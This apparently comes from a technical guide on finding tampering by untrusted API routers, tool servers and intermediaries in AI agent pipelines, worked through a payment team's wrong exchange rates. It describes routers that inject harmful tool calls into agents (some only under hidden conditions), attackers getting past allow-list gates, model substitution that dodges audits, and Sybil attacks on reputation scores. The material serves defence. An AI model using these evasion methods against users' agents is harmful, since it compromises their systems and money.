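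Two of the nine tampered only under certain conditions. One began tampering only after it had handled 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running commands without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A ten-request test would miss the first, and even a thousand requests from a Python project would miss the second. Server A's errors, by contrast, are random, so each further request improves the odds of catching one. Liu and colleagues point out that other routers may have had conditions their tests never met, so nine is a minimum.

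As with probes, such conditions are a reason to compare routes using real invoice amounts and to keep comparing them after a router has passed.

An honest router can also pass traffic to a bad one. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon arrived through them, including 440 coding sessions and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval. Running one's own router removes the outside operator, but the software may still have flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, let any logged-in user make the router send its stored keys to an address of their choice.

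### Defences an agent can run itself

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the router or the model provider. The attack samples were artificial, so the defences probably performed better than they would in practice.

| Defence | Altered commands | Swapped software packages | Conditional attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
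| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. It stops careless attackers, but in another test an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by using an approved domain. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on visible features, such as risky command patterns. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, it caught 43.5 percent of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

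The append-only log stores each request and response, the router's address and a hash of the raw response. It shows which route carried each wrong rate, which the team needs to know to compare the routes, but it does not prevent anything. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so logging all the team's conversions on four routes would take less than half a megabyte a week. The team should remove secrets from the entries and keep the log where no intermediary can reach it.

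Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested how agents handle tampered responses. They inserted 400 harmful tool calls, one per run, into each of three real programming tasks. Without added defences, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode didn't block any of the calls. Restricted modes made no difference. In Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, the ban on changing files is only an instruction to the model, so it doesn't stop a call that the router inserts after the model has replied. The agents' built-in reviews also failed, and the review requests passed through the same router.

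Fu and colleagues then added defences to Claude Code. An approved list of domains and packages blocked 31 to 44 percent of the harmful calls, but 30 to 44 percent of the calls it blocked were harmless. Separate reviewer models, which the researchers reached directly, blocked 39 to 64 percent of the harmful calls. The list did much worse than Liu and colleagues' gate, presumably because all of Liu and colleagues' samples involved downloads or installations and many of Fu and colleagues' did not.

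In a test with four models, task success fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points under attack, so it gave little warning, as in the ProbeID experiment. If the payment team uses a model to review its rates or payments, it should at least route those reviews around the suspect intermediary.

### Locating a fault on a longer chain

A request that passes through seven intermediaries crosses eight links, and a team can't try every alternative for each. Awerbuch, Holmer and colleagues (2002), in *An On-Demand Secure Routing Protocol Resilient to Byzantine Failures*, solved a similar problem for wireless networks in which devices pass on each other's data. The sender trusts only itself and the final recipient, and finds the faulty link like this:

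1. The recipient acknowledges every packet of data. Each acknowledgement includes a code computed with a secret key that only the sender and recipient share, so the devices in between can't forge it. An altered packet fails the recipient's check and counts as lost.
2. The sender tracks the share of recent packets that were lost. If it reaches a set threshold, the sender registers a fault and asks the device at the midpoint for acknowledgements as well.
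3. If the midpoint's acknowledgements arrive and the recipient's don't, the fault is in the second half of the path. If the midpoint's are missing too, it is in the first half. The sender then adds a device in the middle of the faulty half, and repeats this until a single link remains.

Repeatedly halving the search range finds the bad link on a path of n links in about log₂(n) steps, or three steps for eight links. For example, if the devices are numbered from 0 (the sender) to 8 (the recipient) and the link between 5 and 6 is bad, device 4 acknowledges, so the fault is between 4 and 8. Device 6 doesn't, so the fault is between 4 and 6. Device 5 does, so the fault is between 5 and 6. Each step requires the loss rate to reach the threshold again, so one lost packet isn't enough to narrow the search.

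The protocol makes it hard for a dishonest device to mislead the search. The list of devices that must respond travels with ordinary data, so a device that drops the data drops the list too. If a device removes only the list, the search ends at one of that device's own links. Each listed device also waits for the next one's acknowledgement and seals it inside its own acknowledgement, so a dishonest device can't remove just one to make a distant link look faulty.

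The sender blames the link rather than either device because it received a response from device 5 but not from device 6. Device 5 may have failed to pass the packet on, or device 6 may have received it and not responded. Awerbuch and colleagues note that identifying the device at fault is provably impossible in some circumstances, such as when most devices are malicious. A dishonest device can get one of its own links blamed, but not a link between two honest devices.

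Every link starts with a weight of 1, and its weight doubles each time the sender finds it faulty. The sender uses the path with the lowest total weight. If the link between R1 and A has a weight of 2, the path to A through R1 totals 3 and the path through R2 totals 2, so the sender chooses R2. The weight halves once the number of successful deliveries reaches the number of packets lost in the search divided by the threshold. With 10 lost packets and a threshold of 5 percent, that takes 200 deliveries if no other link is under penalty. Because a wrongly blamed link loses traffic only for a while, the sender can use a low threshold.

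As long as one fault-free path exists, the protocol limits losses beyond the tolerated rate to b · k · n · (log₂ n)² packets, where n is the number of devices in the network, k is the number of dishonest ones, and b is the number of lost packets that triggers each step. With eight devices, one of them dishonest, and b equal to 10, the limit is 720. A network can resend lost packets, but 720 wrong payments would be a disaster, so the payment team should run any such search with rate lookups instead of payments.

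Agent chains usually have alternative paths, as the protocol requires, but they break three of its other assumptions:

- **A trusted recipient.** Server A is itself a suspect. If A sends a false rate, every acknowledgement is valid and the search finds nothing, so the method can locate only tampering between A and the team.
- **A known path with shared keys.** The team knows only the first intermediary, and the routers that agents use today don't issue authenticated acknowledgements.
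- **Unaltered messages.** Honest routers often reorder or reformat fields, so a code computed over the whole message would fail on honest traffic.

A company whose own agents relay requests to one another could meet the second and third conditions, because it can give each agent a key and set the message format. It would still have to check the server's answers in some other way.

### Testing for a swapped language model

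The operator of a model router can also substitute a cheaper language model for the one the customer pays for. The answers still come from a real model and may each look fine, so the customer has to compare many of them with the genuine model's answers to detect the substitution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the router and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the responses are by counting the positions where two texts have the same token. The test statistic is

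D = (average similarity within the router's set) + (average similarity within the trusted set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If two responses match in 12 positions on average within each set but in only 9 between the sets, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to 0. To see whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and counts how often D is at least 6.

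With 25 prompts, about ten responses to each and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4 percent of the time. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of four Llama models from nine companies, spending less than a dollar on each version. Eleven responded differently from the original model. A bug or an undisclosed cost-saving setting can have the same effect, so this doesn't prove fraud.

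Unofficial resellers did worse in a later audit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 model offerings from three such services, and 11 failed an identity test based on the models' characteristic responses. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence, not proof. Passing the test also doesn't show what the service will do later.

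Newer tests cost less. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick a number, letter or colour from a short list, because models have different favourites. An audit repeats five such questions for a total of 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, once the tester has recorded the genuine model's answers. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were the same. The Cauchy combination test merges them:

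T = average of tan((0.5 − p) · π), and combined p ≈ 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 63.7 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One revealing question is therefore enough, whereas a plain average would be 0.4 and hide it. The method detected most full swaps among 16 models.

The tests are weaker when a router swaps the model on only some requests. If it swaps the model on 10 percent of them, the difference between the two sets of answers shrinks to a tenth, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats swaps on a small share of requests as both the hard case and the economically important one, because the router saves money while leaving most responses untouched. A router can also recognise unusual test questions and send those to the genuine model. A customer who asks the same five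 questions 50 times each would presumably be easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to avoid this weakness.

False alarms are also a problem. Miao and colleagues found that the genuine model can fail their test when a setting changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit designed to ignore such changes. The audit estimated a substituted share of 0.04 when only the model's randomness setting had changed slightly, and 0.53 when the model itself was different.

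### Answers signed at the source

A router can use the right model and still alter its responses. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to responses that a test router had altered in this way, and the method flagged only 54.2 percent of the runs. They propose that the model's provider sign its responses, as publishers can sign tool definitions.

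The provider signs only the fields that determine the agent's next action: the tool's name, its arguments, the call's identifier and the reason the model stopped. It first puts them into a standard form so that harmless reformatting doesn't invalidate the signature. A small program running alongside the agent checks each response before the agent acts and rejects any without a valid signature, so the router can't get an altered action through by removing the signature. The program gets the provider's public key directly from the provider or has it built in. The router can still read the messages, which it must do to forward them.

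The scheme stopped every altered response in the tests and wrongly rejected none of 694 genuine ones. It added 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167 percent of the model's typical response time of 17.8 seconds. The main obstacle is adoption. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and MCP had no mechanism for signing them.

The same idea would make the source of a wrong rate much easier to find. Server A could sign the amount, the currencies, the rate, and a random number that the team included in its request. The random number stops R1 from passing off yesterday's signed rate as a new one. A wrong rate with a valid signature must have come from A, and the team could skip the three days of comparing routes. If the signature is missing, the team can blame only the link, as in the wireless protocol, because R1 may have removed the signature or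 A may have left it out to shift the blame.

A signature proves where an answer came from but does not prove that it is correct. A's rate of 1.13 would carry a valid signature whether the cause was stale data or a dishonest operator. Signatures also do not stop a router from copying what it reads.

### Routers in attested hardware

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, prevent both tampering and copying by running part of the router in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, with a hash of the program inside the enclave. Their router, AEGIS, works as follows:

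1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles messages. It also records a signed description of the program in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no changes.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program from it, and confirms that the hash matches the one in the log.
3. At the start of each session, the client checks the enclave's attestation against that hash and confirms that its encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.
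4. Only then does the client send its request. The enclave forwards it unchanged to one of a few addresses written into the program.

The public log makes it hard for the operator to show a careful client one program and run another for everybody else. The log still needs outside monitors, because whoever runs it could dishonestly show different clients different lists.

AEGIS blocked tampering, conditional tampering and the copying of credentials in the researchers' tests. Unlike signed responses, it needs nothing from the model provider, but the router's operator has to adopt it. A small request took a median of 5.7 milliseconds longer through AEGIS than with no router. The enclave added 2.0 milliseconds of this, and an ordinary router would have added the other 3.7. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds, and a four-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer.

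An attestation identifies the running program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so somebody has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten flaws in a small test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. Researchers have also broken enclave hardware.

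AEGIS connects to model providers, so R1's operator would have to add server A's address to the program, and clients would have to check the new version. The team could then largely rule out R1 as the cause of a wrong rate. But if A sent 1.13, R1 would pass it on unchanged.

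## Scoring servers by past conduct and by other agents' reports

As the payment team runs probes, live checks and route comparisons, it builds up a list of answers it has judged right or wrong. A reputation score condenses this list into one number per server. Agents can also pool their lists, so a team new to server A can learn from those that have used it. Pooled lists are much harder to use safely than the team's own, because the team can't know whether a stranger's results are genuine.

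### The team's own record

The standard formula comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. A server with r good results and s bad ones scores

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A server's score is (good results + 1) / (total results + 2), which is the expected value of a beta distribution. The distribution is a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far. A server with no results scores 0.5, and one good result raises its score only to 0.67. After 20 good results and 5 bad ones, the score is 21/27, or 0.78.

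That figure gives last year's results the same weight as this morning's. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor. The team multiplies both running totals by this factor before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, if the 20 good results come first, the good total shrinks to 5.19 and the bad total to 4.10, so the score is 0.55. If the five bad results come first, the score is 0.87.

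With a lower factor, the score changes faster after new results but retains less of the server's history. The table compares an honest server, server A with its one error in twenty, and a server that suddenly gets every rate wrong after a long honest record. The last column assumes that the team learns of each error only after overpaying by 300 dollars.

| Forgetting factor | Honest server's score | Server A's average score | Wrong answers in a row before the honest server falls below 0.8 | Overpayment by then |
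|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 2 | $600 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 22 | $6,600 |
| None, after 400 conversions | 1.00 | 0.95 | 100 | $30,000 |

With a factor of 0.9, a single false alarm lowers an honest server's score from 0.92 to 0.83, which is below A's average. It's hard to tell a rare fault from bad luck using a score with a short memory, but a score with a long memory falls slowly when a server suddenly gets much worse. The team can keep both scores for each server and investigate when either drops.

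No factor can make up for poor verdicts. If the team counts every reply without an error message as a good result, A's score will approach 1. The team has to base its verdicts on probes, second servers or the central bank's rate.

### Spending a good name, or changing it

Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. Anyone with a good reputation can use it to commit one large fraud.

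A server can do the same with conversions. Suppose it converts 10 euros correctly 99 times and then gets one 10,000-euro invoice wrong. If every result counts equally, its score is 100/102, or 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If each result counts for its amount in thousands of euros, the server has 0.99 units of good feedback and 10 of bad, and its score is 0.15. Small honest jobs then do little to build the reputation a server needs for a large fraud, though the weighting doesn't prevent the first one.

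An operator can also discard a server's bad record by giving the server a new name, which is known as whitewashing. A server with 5 good results and 20 bad ones scores 0.22, but under a new name it would start again at 0.5. Whitewashing helps whenever a server's score is lower than a newcomer's. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes the remedy in an older system, Sporas, where newcomers start at the minimum score. A new name then gains nothing, but the score cannot distinguish honest newcomers from servers caught cheating.

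Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose that agent marketplaces give new identities a small baseline rank so that callers can find them, then let their influence grow over several reporting periods. New identities can gain influence faster by staking money or proving what software they run. The marketplace's own index checks the reports, so the scheme needs at least a partial central authority.

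The payment team can be more generous to newcomers because a rate lookup is harmless. If it sends an unknown server 59 probes and all the answers are correct, the server scores 60/61, or 0.98, before it handles any payments. A malicious server that behaves well at first would also pass, so the first real invoices should be small.

It also helps to record how much evidence a score contains. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, do this in Cairn, a shared platform on which agents rate tools, MCP servers and other agents. Cairn computes a beta score μ and a confidence c = n/(n + 3), where n is the total weight of the ratings. It then reports

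c · μ + (1 − c) · 0.5

together with c. A server with three perfect ratings has a μ of 0.8 and a c of 0.5, so Cairn reports 0.65. A server with hundreds of recent ratings that average 0.65 gets nearly the same number, but its confidence is close to 1. The first server deserves more tests and the second probably deserves none.

Cairn halves the weight of every rating after three days, which suits services that change often but also lets a server shed a bad record without whitewashing (returning under a new identity). A server with 20 recent ratings of zero scores 0.10. If its operator leaves it idle for twelve days, its score rises back to 0.44, although it has given no good answers in that time.

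### Pooling reports

If ten companies each send server A 92 conversions a week, together they will receive about 46 wrong rates that week. One company alone would need more than two months to receive that many. The simplest way to pool their results is to add up all the good and bad ones and apply the beta formula to the totals.

Jøsang and Ismail also give a rule for discounting reports from agents with a poor or short record. Suppose the team has r₁ good and s₁ bad results with the reporter, and the reporter has r₂ good and s₂ bad results with the server. The reported good results then count as

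2r₁r₂ / ((s₁ + 2)(r₂ + s₂ + 2) + 2r₁)

and the bad ones follow the same formula with s₂ in place of r₂ in the numerator. If the team has had eight good dealings with the reporter and no bad ones, a report of 20 good results and 5 bad ones counts as 4.6 good and 1.1 bad. A stranger's report counts for nothing, because r₁ is zero. This shuts out fresh false identities, but also nearly every honest agent the team hasn't met.

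Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, extend the circle by also asking the acquaintances of acquaintances. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks full of fake files. It works as follows:

1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and sets negative results to zero.
2. It divides these values by their sum, so that its trust in all others adds up to 1. Otherwise a dishonest agent could boost its friends by reporting enormous values.
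3. Each agent's global score is the sum of the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own global scores. Since each score depends on the others, the network repeats the calculation until the scores settle. With 1,000 agents this took fewer than ten rounds.
4. In every round, a fixed share a of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders.

Step 4 matters most for security. Suppose a network has four agents: P, which is pre-trusted, an honest agent H, and two accomplices, M and N. P places 90 percent of its trust in H and 10 percent in M, which has done some honest work. H trusts only P, while M and N trust only each other. Without step 4, a little trust flows to the accomplices in each round and none comes back, so they eventually hold all of it. With step 4 and a set to 0.2, the scores settle at 0.47 for P, 0.34 for H, 0.10 for M and 0.08 for N, which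 leaves the accomplices with about 19 percent of the trust.

In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70 percent of the agents worked together to subvert it. Kamvar and colleagues stress that this depends on the choice of pre-trusted agents, none of which can belong to a malicious group. In an open network, whoever chooses these agents has a small degree of central authority.

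EigenTrust has other weaknesses as a guide to tool servers. After step 1, a server with a terrible record looks the same as one that nobody has tried. The method also assumes that agents that supply good files give honest reports, but an operator could easily supply good files and dishonest reports. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that a single global score mixes different kinds of work. For instance, a server could earn its score with weather reports and then use it to attract requests for currency conversions.

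### Why false identities defeat most scores

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence over a score or vote. Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources.

Filtering out unusual reports can make scores less accurate. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a filter for beta scores that drops any rater whose ratings of a seller are far from the overall score, recomputes the score, and repeats until there are no more raters to drop. If an attacker's false identities outnumber the honest raters, the filter removes the honest raters.

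Cheng and Friedman proved more generally in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation function resists false identities unless it gives everyone the same score. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom, so it ignores who is asking and gives nobody a special position.

To prove this, suppose the attacker's server ranks below the best server. The attacker creates a false copy of every other agent in the network and makes the copies rate one another, and the attacker's server, exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves that share only the attacker's server. The best server and its copy differ only in name, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. Because the attacker owns the copy, the attacker now ranks first or ties for first.

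A score can escape this result only if it has a particular starting point, such as the asking agent's own experience or a list of trusted agents. This probably explains why two simulations had such different outcomes. EigenTrust withstood a dishonest majority because it had pre-trusted agents. Cairn's scores treat all raters alike, and Chard and colleagues found that detection of colluding groups collapsed once those groups were no longer a minority.

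### RAPS: starting from first-hand experience

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, a system in which agents publish messages and software forwards each message to agents that have declared an interest in its subject. RAPS avoids agents with a bad reputation. Reputation starts from each agent's own experience, and there is no global score. Each agent keeps three beta ratings of every other agent it deals with: one for the quality of its work as seen first-hand, one for the honesty of its reports about other agents, and an overall rating.

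When agent X receives work from agent Y, RAPS updates X's ratings like this:

1. A language model acting as X's watchdog judges the work acceptable or not. The verdict goes into the first-hand and overall ratings, and older verdicts fade.
2. X may ask a few other agents for their own first-hand ratings of Y.
3. X compares each report with its overall rating. It divides the difference between the two means by the combined uncertainty, √(variance of the report + variance of X's rating). If the result reaches a set threshold, the report counts against the witness's honesty.
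4. X uses a report if it passes this test or if the witness has earned trust before. It adds the report's counts to the overall rating at a fraction of their full weight.

(As printed, the formula for step 4 would trust witnesses that often fail the test, which is presumably a slip.)

For example, suppose X has seen Y fail once in 20 tasks, so its beta rating puts Y's failure rate at 2/22, or 9.1 percent. One witness claims 15 failures in 20. The means differ by 0.64, which is 5.8 times the combined uncertainty of 0.11. X rejects the report because this ratio is above the threshold of 2. Another witness claims 3 failures in 20, which gives a ratio of 0.9, so X accepts the report. At a tenth of full weight, this report raises X's estimate only from 9.1 to 9.9 percent.

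Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, with some agents instructed to give misleading reasoning.

| Honest and adversarial agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |

The last row is the most impressive, because accuracy hardly falls even though the adversaries have a majority. But the watchdog could judge the answers itself, since a capable model can answer most MMLU questions. To check exchange rates, it would need an outside source. The comparison also removes the whole reputation system at once, so it doesn't show how much witnesses and first-hand checks each contribute. In MeshHeal's tests, RAPS did far less well with agents that got worse halfway through.

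The witness test is weakest when an agent most needs advice. An agent that has never dealt with Y starts from a flat rating with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. No report can score above 1.73 against that rating, so with a threshold of 2 the agent accepts any report, including the claim of 15 failures that X rejected. Liars can also gradually shift an experienced agent's estimate. If X collected fifty reports of 3 failures in 20 and gained no new experience, its estimate would rise from 9 to 17 percent, and reports of higher failure rates would then pass.

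### Accusations against honest servers

The operator of server B profits if other teams stop using server A, so it has a reason to report errors that never happened. A sincere accusation can also be wrong. For example, a company that reaches A only through a dishonest intermediary, R1, will see wrong rates and blame A for them.

Cairn limits the effect of any one accuser. A single rating of zero lowers an unrated server's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In the simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that rated everybody else zero caused almost no false verdicts while they were a small minority. As their number approached that of the honest raters, Cairn's scores led to false verdicts against nearly all the honest agents. The change was sudden, so even months of good performance by a score are little indication of whether false identities are about to outnumber real ones.

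An honest server that has been wrongly accused needs new requests to show that it is reliable. Chard and colleagues compared ways of choosing which agent gets the next request, and measured how well the resulting scores identified agents that always answered wrongly. They used F1, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. Choosing agents at random gave an F1 of 1.00, and choosing them in proportion to their scores gave 0.94. A strict rule that used only agents above a minimum score and confidence gave 0.07, because low-rated agents got no more requests and so produced no new evidence. An honest agent below either minimum would stay excluded for the same reason. MeshHeal's recovery probes avoid this by sending excluded agents an occasional task.

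Evidence that others can check would help more than any formula. If servers signed each answer together with the request and the time, an accuser could publish the signed rate of 1.13, and anyone could compare it with that day's market rate. Neither the accuser nor R1 could forge a signed answer. For summaries and other answers without a clear right or wrong, readers would still have to judge the quality.

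### An open reputation registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Anyone can post feedback about a registered agent, and some of these agents offer their services over MCP. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all of the roughly 155,000 feedback records on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

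| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged as coordinated false identities | Rated agents with no other feedback | Median cost of moving a score past 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, directly or through other reviewers. A common source doesn't prove fraud, because one platform may set up wallets for many unrelated customers. But in the largest groups, reviewers gave one agent after another the same few scores and labels, which looks much more like the work of a program than of independent customers.

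The registry's only rule against self-rating bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but the owner can get around this by using a new wallet. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the feedback came with no proof of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had made any payment of the usual kind during the study.

The costs in the table are low because of how the registry averages ratings. If an agent has ten ratings with a mean of 80, ten more ratings of 100 raise the mean to 90 and cost 2.7 cents on Base. For the median agent, one added rating was enough to change the score. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of changing its score.

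Lowering a score is just as cheap. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so one rating of about −155,000 would lower the mean of the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales and a median, which a single extreme value can't move. Those changes would stop this attack but wouldn't make false identities expensive, and outvoting all 1,552 ratings on Base would still cost only about 4.20 dollars.

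The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves it to other services to select reviewers and compute scores. This would require reviewer reputations, which don't exist yet. Xiong and colleagues also recommend counting all reviewers with the same funder as one, tying each review to a payment or task, and making influence cost more where more money is at stake.

### Anduin: scores from payments

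*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out reviews and uses only the payments. The data come from x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The dataset contains 66 million payments collected between March and August 2026, totaling $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. All four researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used for most of these payments. Circle gains if agents rely on such payments.

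Anduin rates a provider separately for each buyer, starting from providers that the buyer already pays. Suppose the payment team has paid server B 10 dollars. Another company has paid B 4 dollars and has also paid server D, which the team has never used, 20 dollars. The path from the team to D has three links:

team —$10— B —$4— other company —$20— D

Anduin treats each amount as the capacity of a pipe. The smallest capacity limits how much can flow from one end to the other, so D scores 4. When there are several paths, the basic version calculates the maximum flow through all of them together.

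An attacker can forge this score for its own server by posing as the other company. It pays the 20 dollars to itself, so it loses only the transaction fees. It doesn't get back the 4 dollars it pays B, so a score of 4 costs about 4 dollars. If the attacker splits the money among four false companies that pay B one dollar each, the total is still 4. Ramji and colleagues prove that a forged score can't exceed what the attacker pays to honest providers, however many identities it creates. This result doesn't contradict Cheng and Friedman's, because Anduin's scores depend on who is asking.

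In the basic version, no score can exceed what the buyer itself has spent, so providers often tie. This happened for 78 percent of buyers. An amplified version keeps the limit on forged scores but multiplies the capacity of the buyer's link to a known provider by the number of that provider's other customers who have also paid the candidate. If the team has paid B 4 dollars, one customer has paid B and D 8 dollars each, and another has paid them 1 dollar each, D's basic score is 4 and its amplified score is 8.

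### How well Anduin predicts, and what an attack costs

Ramji and colleagues computed scores from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid an established provider that was new to them, so the test covers a small and active minority. These buyers had an average of about 381 candidate providers each. The researchers also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to make its own provider rank first for all 813 buyers.

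| Method | Put the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Share of the buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Anduin, basic | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% (23.6% at best) | $8,259 | 20% |

Collaborative filtering recommends providers that many customers of the buyer's own providers also use. It predicts about as well as Anduin. The 23.6 percent comes from a version that uses the logarithm of the amounts, whereas the researchers measured attack costs on plain amounts plus fees, for which the figure is 22.8 percent. Anduin's real advantage is that an attack costs 23 times as much. (Ranking by number of customers looks safe only for first place, because a few providers have enormous counts. A place in the top ten costs 848 dollars.)

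These costs are still low in absolute terms. An attacker could spend 291 dollars to reach first place for the largest buyer, which had spent 12,612 dollars. If the payment team pays one cent per lookup, its 1,200 conversions in 90 days cost 12 dollars, and in the basic version an attacker could reach the highest possible score for about that much. One wrong rate on a 10,000-euro invoice costs the team 300 dollars. Anduin ties the cost of an attack to what the buyer spends on the service, which can be far less than the harm a wrong answer does.

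### TraceRank, and which payers count

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, also treat payments as endorsements, but their method, TraceRank, starts from a list of payers whose reputations come from outside data, such as trading results or social media. It then passes reputation along payments, giving more weight to large and recent ones. In their example, 10,000 new wallets each pay a spam service one dollar, while 50 experienced customers pay a good service 5,000 dollars in total. The good service ranks higher because the new wallets have no reputation to pass on.

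TraceRank gives every service one score for all buyers, so a buyer with no history can use the score at once, whereas Anduin can't rate anything for such a buyer. But somebody has to choose TraceRank's outside data, which brings back the problem of EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. Shi and Joo leave measurements of ranking quality for future work.

Their formula also has a weakness that they don't discuss. A service's score depends on the average reputation of its payers, weighted by payment, so a rival can lower it by sending payments from wallets with no reputation. If the 50 customers in the example paid 100 dollars each, about 333 new payments of one dollar would halve what those customers add to the good service's score, and the service would lose its rank, though it would keep the money. This attack doesn't work on Anduin, because extra payments never reduce a flow.

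### What payments can't show

A score based on payments can be high even when a provider's answers are wrong. Server A's customers keep paying because they don't notice the wrong rates, so Anduin would rate A highly. Ramji and colleagues measured how well the scores predict the next purchase, which doesn't show whether the buyer got correct results. Popularity can be unrelated to quality. When Chard and colleagues had a language model judge comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, the model's scores had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents had received.

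The limit on forged scores also holds only if no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider. A server that gives correct rates for six months will attract honest customers, whose payments raise its score at no cost to its operator. If it then starts to cheat, its score falls only as customers leave and old payments drop out of the 90-day window.

Anduin also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. This fails if one of them is sabotaged later. Suppose an attacker captures server B and starts receiving its income. The false company's payment to B now goes back to the attacker, so the attack costs only the fee on two payments, about 3.4 cents at the average rate. For that, the attacker can give its own server D a score of 10, the full amount the team has paid B. To prevent this, the team would have to remove B from its list of known providers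 before looking for a replacement. Anduin doesn't show when this is necessary, so the team would have to learn of the takeover from its own checks on B's answers.

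## Switching to another route, and how attackers exploit the switch

Once the payment team has good evidence against server A, it can send its conversions to B or C. If the evidence points to intermediary R1, the team can keep using A but reach it through R2. Changing the route may take one line of configuration, but it doesn't revoke keys the suspect may hold, correct wrong rates already in the accounts, or resolve payments that stopped halfway. An attacker who expects the team to leave one server can also try to influence which one it uses next.

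### The switching procedure

1. **Stop new calls.** The software around the model removes the suspect's tools from the list the model can call, and discards any answers that still arrive.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The team cancels every key the suspect held or could have read, at the service that issued it.
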